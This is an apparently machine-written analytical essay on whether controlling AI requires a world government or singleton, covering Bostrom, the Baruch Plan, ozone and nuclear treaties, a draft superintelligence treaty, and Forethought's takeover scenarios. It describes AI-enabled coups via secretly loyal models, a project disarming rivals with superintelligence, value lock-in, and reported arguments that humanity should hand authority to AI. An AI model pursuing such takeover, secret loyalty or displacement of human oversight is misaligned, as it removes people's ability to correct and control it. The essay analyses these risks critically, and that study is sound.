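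Bostrom's general remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If anyone could build a devastating weapon at home, the police would have to be able to watch nearly everyone all the time. If the danger came from states racing each other, domestic policing would not help, because the governments that control the police would be the ones racing. AI could present both problems. A world government could in principle address both, since its police could go anywhere and it would have no rival states to race against. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous technology is invented, so a treaty negotiated afterwards would come too late.

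Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and stresses the dangers of relying too much on governance.

Even if the hypothesis is true, premise 3 does not follow. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition requires a reliable way to solve coordination problems, and a treaty that states reliably kept would be one. Bostrom is also describing what it would take to handle any dangerous technology, and controlling just one may take much less. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody would need their own synthesis machine. Monitored data centres could likewise rent out AI chips. This would not protect anyone from other dangerous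 technologies, but premise 3 is only about AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments considered putting nuclear technology under a global enforcer. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led American science during the war, expected the American and British lead in nuclear weapons to last no more than three or four years. They thought only international agreements could protect against the arms race that would follow, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their ideas shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

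Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would not only inspect but also control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than anyone else to recognize cheating. It would license nations and their citizens to carry out safer activities, such as running research reactors. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world to avoid putting too much in one country.

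Ownership would make inspection simpler. An inspector who finds a national plant enriching uranium has to work out what the uranium is for. If only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, finding anyone else running one would prove a violation.

Punishment was more difficult. Baruch warned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Any permanent member of the Security Council could also veto a punishment. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but would have kept the veto on other matters. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate control system was working.

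The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament, through an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the US ambassador in Moscow noted in a June telegram (Smith, 1946). On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. The Authority would have made decisions by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out that the United States could count on the majority. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and argued that the plan violated the Charter. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had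 its veto, and never took effect.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. The plan would have sent foreign inspectors across Soviet territory while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviets were also working on their own bomb, which they tested in 1949. The University of Maryland's archive of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

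The episode weakens the case for a global enforcer as the solution to holdouts, because a state can also hold out against creating the enforcer. Abolishing the veto would also have changed less than it seemed to, because Baruch did not propose an army for the Authority. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would probably have meant a war between states. He recognized that governments would not give up a winning weapon without some guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself. An authority able to offer that guarantee would have been much closer to a world government than one that ran uranium mines.

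### Treaties without a world state

After the plan failed, states limited nuclear weapons by treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built bombs, while North Korea joined, left and then tested one. Four failures in more than fifty years is a fairly good record for arms control, but with superintelligence even one failure might be too many.

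The strongest states have also limited themselves. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals by more than four thousand warheads each. They shared data from missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. No higher authority enforced the treaty, but each side had a reason to comply because the other could stop complying. Reciprocity can also end a treaty, as when the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations.

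The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also used trade. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later to stop exporting to them, so a country that stayed outside lost much of its market and supply. Clubs of states use similar penalties against outsiders.

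The protocol also lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind members who voted against them. Members have generally decided by consensus, though. A member that strongly objected could withdraw, but it would then face the trade restrictions. The protocol therefore gives a large group a common procedure with some power over dissenters, without a world government.

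Later agreements turned the cuts into a phase-out, and every UN member had joined by 2009. The world has eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers broke the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again. This happened without a global police force, but the cheating went on for several years. The delay was tolerable because ozone damage depends on total emissions, and a few years of cheating by some producers added relatively little to the total. Chemical companies also had substitutes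 to sell, so a holdout gained little from sticking with CFCs. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might expect to gain a great deal, and a few years' delay in catching it could be fatal.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is an attempt to apply similar methods to a weakest-link danger. States would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the treaty's threshold for monitoring a training run, but about two years to reach its threshold for banning one. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

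Better algorithms would undermine these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the cluster limit would have to drop from 16 chips to less than one to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans some research into better training methods and chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. This may be feasible, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, but it makes the treaty much more intrusive than rules about data centres would be.

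Inspections would depend heavily on the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run above the monitoring threshold. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But the two countries' Executive Council would have to approve the request unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and having both countries run their own intelligence operations.

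An earlier version was closer to Baruch's plan. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have had seats but no vetoes, and a majority could have ordered a challenge inspection. The version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in conference proceedings published in July 2026 keeps the two-power council. So even people who want a very strict halt have moved away from a central authority, mainly to give each great power the assurance it needs with the least loss of autonomy.

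In practice, the treaty would also bind states that hadn't joined. Members would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft forbids using such attacks to annex territory or change a regime, and other members promise not to retaliate. A member could attack without the council's permission, but the council would review the attack afterwards. A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it started building again. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies.

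Governments are far from agreeing to anything like this. The day after meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

### Whether the treaty would be a singleton

The treaty would not be even a treaty-limited singleton, because nobody could overrule the United States or China, and the treaty's technical staff would have no army. A small country with a secret data centre might find the difference hard to notice, since the two powers could bomb it for breaking rules it never accepted. But they could do so only while they agreed, or at least while neither protected the country from the other.

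The treaty is weakest at restraining the two leading powers, where a singleton would be most useful. If China cheated, the United States could threaten to resume the race, but an air strike on Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. A world government might not do much better. Unless it had already disarmed China, using force there could start the same war, even if the action legally counted as policing.

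There may be ways to restrain both powers without putting an authority above them. The draft suggests kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. *Treaty-Following AI* explores building AI agents that abide by the treaties their states have signed, which could make some otherwise unworkable agreements possible. Each side would still have to check that the other had not secretly built chips or agents without these controls.

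Premise 3 is therefore too strong. Binding everyone requires that someone can find and stop a holdout, but several states could share that ability. How long they could do without a singleton depends largely on how much hardware dangerous AI needs. If a home computer were ever enough, some governments would have to force others to police their populations closely, and a world government would look much more necessary.

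It also matters how quickly a state could build a superintelligence after breaking the agreement. The draft acknowledges that this might happen soon if AI chips are left in existence. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give the others time to respond. If a cheat needed only a few weeks, sanctions would be too slow, and the others might have to choose between attacking at once and accepting whatever terms the winner imposed.

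## Whether the first superintelligence project would become a world government

A singleton could also arise without states agreeing to create one. If a single project built superintelligence well before anyone else, it might be able to impose its terms on the rest of the world. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such a project could become a de facto world government. A company's board with this much power would be a singleton but not strictly a world government, because it is not a public institution. If the argument is right, a singleton might arise even if premise 3 is false and nobody needs one to control AI.

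### How a project could end up in charge

Forethought assumes that developers can align AI, so someone has to decide what it obeys. Suppose a project is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It might write a constitution for its AI, as Anthropic did for Claude. But the constitution will be unclear in some cases, and the project will sometimes want to change it. The most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decisions. Since the AI would help build its successors, the board would by default control those too.

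The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research even more. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Five generations would take about 23 months, and the fifth would take about three weeks. If each took 90% as long as the one before, five would take about four years. If each took longer than the one before, because researchers had already found the easy improvements, there would be no explosion.

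A large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. These abilities would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could force the project to give up its power, but it could choose to, perhaps by publishing its model or handing it to political leaders.

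The board might not keep final authority in practice. Forethought acknowledges that a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, and its *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note argues that humans would not stay in charge, because rulers who wanted to match their AI's intelligence would soon stop being human in any ordinary sense, and an AI that blocked every threat to human rule would itself be in control. These objections are mostly about who would run the singleton, so they give little reason to doubt that one would exist.

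A project might also choose not to use its advantage. One comment on Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) predicts that laboratories would not try to block their rivals, because this would be risky, probably illegal and none of their business. But Herd expects self-improving AGI to spread if nobody stops it. A project that held back could therefore lose its lead, and its leaders might decide to act while they still could.

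### What the argument depends on

According to Forethought, the outcome depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is how fast AI improves. Scale is how long the rapid improvement continues, and therefore how capable the final system is. Concentration is how far the project can get without relying on anyone else, such as its chip suppliers. Forethought says current evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated, but it does not claim to know any of the three. It also lists less dramatic possibilities, including one in which bottlenecks slow AI progress and competitors soon catch up.

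Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of organization to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more military and police power, can monitor it, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. Governments have already shown some willingness to intervene. Herd's essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, cites a government shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that governments are starting to recognize the security risks.

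A government-led project has no such authority above it. Private companies run the leading projects today, so the most likely route to a singleton is for a government to take one over. Forethought expects that a government would intervene if a company reached superintelligence first, but hastily and without involving other countries. This is one reason Forethought prefers a project run by several democracies from the start.

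### The evidence in 2026

The leading developers' models are close in capability. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, the firm ranked Google's newest release, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and trail the leaders by some months. These comparisons may understate the gaps between developers, because a company can use a stronger model for its own research before releasing it.

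A lead of a few months is not enough to dominate the world at today's pace, but it could be during an intelligence explosion. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader six months later. If each generation of AI takes 90% as long as the one before, the rival has finished its fourth generation when the leader finishes its fifth. If each takes half as long, the rival has finished only its first. The small gap between today's developers is therefore reassuring only if progress does not speed up too sharply.

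Some evidence suggests that AI development is speeding up. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

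The estimate relies heavily on one index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. If so, it believes it knows things its rivals do not, which is weak evidence that progress is becoming more concentrated.

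An explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a single doubling would not be enough. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old rate for five years, it would make ten years' progress, which would be dramatic but might leave its rivals time to respond. Nobody yet knows whether the acceleration will compound, but Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

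The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks it probably will. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecast, so the forecast is not independent evidence of an acceleration. Their model's failure to predict current progress is also some reason to doubt its predictions about the future, although this time it underestimated the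 speed of progress.

Google DeepMind may be affected too. In an interview published on 29 November, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. An interview remark is much weaker evidence than METR's measurements, and even if AI does a lot of the research, the pace may not keep rising.

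There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one leading company, but much less that the speed-up will compound, and there is little sign so far that any developer is pulling far ahead. A project could still become dominant, but the present situation would have to change.

### What rivals could do

Rivals might catch up by themselves, especially if the intelligence explosion slowed before the leader could use its advantage. They might not need to match the leader to prevent a takeover. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that the ability needed to take over the world rises with everyone's technology. A gun gives its inventor little power once other people have guns. Similarly, a system that could dominate today's world might not be able to dominate one in which a dozen states had systems six months behind it. The protection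 those systems gave would depend on how much AI had improved in the six months.

Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and might be able to steal the model itself. The theft would erase the leader's advantage in software but not in chips. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run far fewer AI researchers and would start to fall behind again. The thief would also have to make sure the stolen model no longer obeyed its original owners.

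Forethought adds that other countries could demand access to the model by threatening war or refusing to supply parts needed to make chips. The second threat is plausible because the supply chain runs through several countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But the leading country could keep using the chips it already had, so an embargo would work only if the intelligence explosion needed many more. A threat of war would work faster. A nuclear power that expected to lose its independence for good might be willing to carry out such a threat, and the leading country might believe it.

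These threats can work only if rivals know when to make them. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not tell whether progress was closer to 1.3 or 3 times its old rate. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. Its government might threaten war over an intelligence explosion that was not happening, or recognize a real one only after the leader could disarm it. Governments that wanted to preserve a balance of power would therefore have to monitor each other's AI research before an emergency.

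### The case for a single holder

Most people who take Forethought's scenario seriously see it as something to prevent or at least to make less autocratic. Herd argues that having one person or a small group control superintelligence may be safer than giving it to everyone. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The first superintelligences will probably follow their owners' instructions, whatever those are.
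2. An owner could use one to invent new weapons or build a still more powerful AI.
3. If many people have one, sooner or later somebody will use it catastrophically, unless defenders can stop every kind of attack or somebody can stop the attackers in advance.
4. Defences against every kind of attack are unlikely, and stopping attackers in advance would require surveillance of almost everyone, which would concentrate power again.
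5. A single holder would probably treat people well enough to be less dangerous than widespread access.

Herd compares superintelligence to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. Ordinary guns give each owner a small, fixed amount of power, so many armed citizens can balance one another. But an AI that can improve itself can become more powerful, and the first owner willing to use it ruthlessly might defeat all the others. This resembles Bostrom's worry about inventions that let anyone destroy a city, except that superintelligence could lead to many such inventions.

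The fifth step depends on Herd's view that most people feel more empathy than sadism, and that rulers have usually been cruel because they needed wealth, feared rivals or believed flattering advisers. Someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. Herd expects such a person to become kinder over the years. He puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%, but stresses that this is a guess. He would prefer a slowdown or pause to either option. He also thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, and supports wide access to AI that cannot yet improve itself or easily create superweapons.

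A commenter on the essay called the psychological claim wishful thinking. The commenter argued that someone who hurts others for a small profit is not harmless just because their motive is not sadism, since good people resist such temptations. Herd replied that profit would be irrelevant to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else, so even slight goodwill would be enough. This reply answers the point about money better than the point about character. People can also want obedience, admiration or the victory of a religion, and wealth does not satisfy those desires. A well-meaning ruler could also impose a mistaken ideology on everyone.

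History also gives some reason for doubt. Leopold II was a fairly good king to the Belgians, but his agents brutalized the Congolese, over whom his power was far less limited. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, while a future ruler would not need anyone's labour. But people whose labour is not needed also lose one of their main ways to bargain. No ruler in history has been completely secure, so we cannot tell from history which effect would be stronger.

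### Whether defence can keep pace

The most important objection is to the fourth step. Critics of Herd's view argue that defenders will have powerful AI too. If someone designs a virus in a basement, another person's AI could design a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI could stop a cyberattack. Larger weapons would be easier for large states to detect. On this view, individuals would still be unable to threaten the whole world, because the world's defences would improve along with their weapons.

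The risk depends on how many people hold a superintelligence and how often defenders stop attacks. If a thousand people each had one, and each had a 0.1% chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. If defenders stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance that one succeeded would be about 0.1% a year, or 5% over fifty years, which is within Herd's range for the risk from a single holder. With ten holders, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 1% a year.

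Defenders might do well against some weapons and badly against others. They can copy a software patch to millions of computers in hours, but they have to manufacture a vaccine and get it to people while the virus spreads by itself. There is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, which states prevent mainly by threatening to retaliate. Such threats don't work against someone who is anonymous or wants to die. Herd is therefore right that defenders would have to succeed in every area, but this does not mean they would have to watch everyone. They could watch the relatively few places that make synthetic DNA or contain large numbers of chips, as long as dangerous work still required those places.

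Surveillance might not require a single ruler either. Herd himself suggests that many parties could jointly run a monitoring system, using encryption and AI systems that anyone could verify. It would answer questions about security without revealing information that would let someone abuse it. Nobody has built such a system globally, but if it is possible, AI could spread widely without leading to catastrophe or to one all-powerful party watching everyone.

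Herd's comparison also does not distinguish between using a superintelligence and controlling it. AI companies already sell access to powerful models while refusing some dangerous requests. Billions of people could use a superintelligence this way without being able to have it create a new plague. Somebody would still have to set the restrictions, but several bodies could share that power even if the system ran in one place.

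Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to a single holder because people could never escape it. In an interview discussed in *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, he said that putting all power into one organization would create the most powerful "big brother" ever. His objection matters even if Herd's odds are right, because governments that allowed wide access could still restrict it if a few early attacks did limited damage, but if they gave everything to one holder and chose badly, nobody could take it back.

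## What concentrated global control puts at risk

According to Premise 4, a global authority over AI would concentrate power so much that the people running it, rather than humanity, would have control. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve problems that nothing else can, but he also describes the danger of a bad one. Individual states can go bad too, but if a singleton went bad, all of civilization would go bad with it.

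### What a bad singleton removes

A badly run state faces pressure from other states. In Bostrom's account, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, inventions from abroad may reach it, and more successful societies may inspire its people to reform or revolt. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who stayed watched West German television. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge lost power in 1979 because Vietnam invaded. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other country for people to move to or learn from, and none that could invade to remove the government.

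These pressures matter because the harm depends on how long bad governments last as well as how often they arise. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of falling under a terrible government, and a terrible government has a 5% chance each year of losing power. In the long run, the country spends about 17% of its time under terrible governments. If the chance of a terrible government losing power drops to 0.1% a year, that share rises to about 91%. Making terrible governments arise a tenth as often would then reduce the share only to 50%.

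A treaty-limited singleton would leave most of these pressures in place, because states would still compete over everything except AI. But nobody outside it could test its decisions about AI. If it banned a harmless kind of medical AI, no state could show that the AI was harmless by using it. The singleton might also keep powerful AI for enforcement while denying it to everyone else, which would make the singleton very hard to remove.

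Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. This variety would help expose honest mistakes, but it would protect less against rulers who had gone bad, since they could abolish it.

### Kant's soulless despotism

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a single state ruling all peoples would become a soulless despotism, stifle the seeds of good, and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of separate states, and thought differences of language and religion would help keep them separate.

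When Kant wrote, orders could take months to cross an empire. A ruler had to trust distant governors, who could lie, keep the taxes or rebel. AI could translate every language, compare a governor's reports with satellite images and bank records, or replace the governor. It might therefore prevent the collapse Kant expected.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical about what AI can do for governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. Even a very capable central AI would have to find out what people wanted, and frightened people have good reason to lie about it.

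If AI did make a universal state last, Kant's objection would become stronger, because people could no longer count on the state's collapse to free them from despotism. Rulers often want more than obedience to reasonable laws, and AI would help them get it. This weakens one possible defense of world government, which is that rulers would have less need to be despots if their laws worked everywhere.

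### How AI could make power last

Totalitarian regimes have so far been fairly short-lived. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that they ended either because foreign powers defeated them or because new leaders relaxed the system they inherited. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began to reform Mao's economy two years after Mao's death.

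In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes need successors who still believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, they must either expose those successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and anything that solves the succession problem the great technological one.

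He developed the argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 25% if the world came to have only one country, and at 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall. Nobody can measure such probabilities, but the gap between them shows how much he thought independent countries protect each other.

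AI could help a regime with surveillance, obedience and succession. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still could not listen to every conversation. AI could track nearly everyone's messages and movements without a large staff who might turn against the regime.

Rulers have also depended on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, but the officers refused and the coup failed within days. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might carry out any order from whoever controlled them.

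Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who wrote Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways in which this could help a small group take over a country:

- The leaders of a government or company could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to them alone.
- Someone with access to the training process could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which might spread as those systems helped to build their successors or military equipment.
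- A few people could get exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

A head of state might use these advantages to gradually dismantle courts and elections. Others might take over the army's machines or build their own army.

To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for secret loyalties, guard them against tampering, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They also want governments to set rules for the legitimate use of AI and to avoid handing an army's systems to any one person or supplier.

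Such measures could even make AI soldiers safer than human ones, who have often obeyed criminal orders. But an authority that trained its own AI soldiers could train them to obey such orders too, so someone outside its control would have to inspect them. A global authority would have no foreign government to inspect its soldiers, so its constitution would have to provide for inspectors, such as an independent court or a rival branch.

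A ruler might no longer need a human successor if he could train an AI to judge questions as he would and leave it in charge after his death. This could produce lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace a set of rulers or values. According to *what is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines an AGI singleton's values as locked in if they do not change over time.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a digital institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget things and reinterpret the founding documents, whereas a digital system can store its goals exactly, keep many copies, compare them regularly and restore any that have changed.

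A calculation shows why copying is so effective. Suppose nine copies of an AI vote once a year on whether its goals have changed, and each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupt at the time of the vote. Corrupt copies can outvote the others only if at least five are corrupt, which happens about once in 80 million votes. Over a million years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 1.2%.

This assumes that the copies fail independently. A flaw in the original would be in all nine, and comparing them would preserve it. The developers could have misunderstood what the ruler wanted, for example, or the ruler could have misunderstood what was good. A single cyberattack might also corrupt every copy at once.

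Lock-in is therefore possible in principle, but not necessarily likely. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, called his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. 80,000 Hours calls it a tall order for a regime to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. However, anyone who captured a global authority with real power over every state would already dominate much of the world.

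### Bad rulers, lasting mistakes and domination

Critics of concentrated power often merge three complaints that need different answers. One is that the rulers may be bad. Herd argues that a secure ruler with an obedient superintelligence would probably be kind, but this answers only that complaint.

Another objection is that nobody could correct the rulers' mistakes. Kind rulers can still be wrong about which risks are worth taking or how other people ought to live, and people who depend on their favour may be afraid to say so.

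The third complaint is that being at someone's mercy is wrong even if they are kind and wise. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit calls this domination, which he describes as a power to interfere in other people's choices without having to consider their interests and opinions. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but only while the master allows it, so he has to keep the master in a good mood. Everyone on Earth would be in a similar position under Herd's kind ruler.

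Pettit argues that a law restricts people without dominating them if they share control over the government that makes it. So whether a democratic world republic would dominate its citizens depends on how much control they would really have.

Such a republic would do fairly well on the first complaint. Its voters could elect a bad government, but they could also use their votes to remove it and correct many of its mistakes.

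Mistakes that most voters shared would be harder to correct. In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and reformers elsewhere could point to the result. If one global electorate had decided the question that year, it would almost certainly have voted no, and no country could have gone first. A world republic could leave such questions to its provinces, but it could not leave dangerous AI to them if one careless province could endanger everyone.

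Permanent minorities would still risk domination. India and China together have more than a third of the world's population, so the voters of a small country could lose every vote that mattered to them. A constitution could protect some of their rights, but only if the majority couldn't change it whenever it liked.

Defenders of world government reply that people are already at the mercy of powers they do not control. Kenyans have no vote on American or Chinese AI policy, although an AI disaster in either country might kill them. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Global Democracy* (2008) that humanity needs a world government to secure peace, justice and a liveable environment, and that an elected world parliament should control it. On this view, a world republic would give most people more control over their lives than they have now.

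In his later book, *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), Tännsjö accepts that a world government might begin as a despotism, set up to deal with the climate crisis, and argues that people could make it democratic afterwards. Countries have done this. After Franco died in 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, helped to dismantle Spain's dictatorship. Spain also wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies, and most of the army refused to support a coup in 1981.

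Spain's transition depended on attractive neighbours, soldiers who could choose sides, and a successor with different aims. A despotic singleton would have no neighbours, and AI could remove the other two conditions. Tännsjö's reply is therefore much stronger for a world government that is democratic from the start than for one that promises to become democratic later.

Premise 4 does not hold for every possible global authority, because citizens who can remove their rulers have some control over them. But elections alone would not secure that control, because citizens would also need to be sure that the authority's machines would obey the result.

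### Whether the top would stay human

Premise 4 also assumes that the people who run the authority would keep making its decisions. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should keep making the decisions. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

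Supporters argued that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compared this with self-driving cars, which people ought to use if they prove safer than human drivers. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it.

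Anthropic told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei himself replied the same day. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

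Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that his view of using AI for such tasks was mixed. The distinction helps explain some of his earlier remarks. Mills reported that in February Amodei had favoured letting AI make decisions on which lives depend, but had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

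Other companies' leaders also opposed a handover:

- **Meta:** Alexandr Wang, its AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
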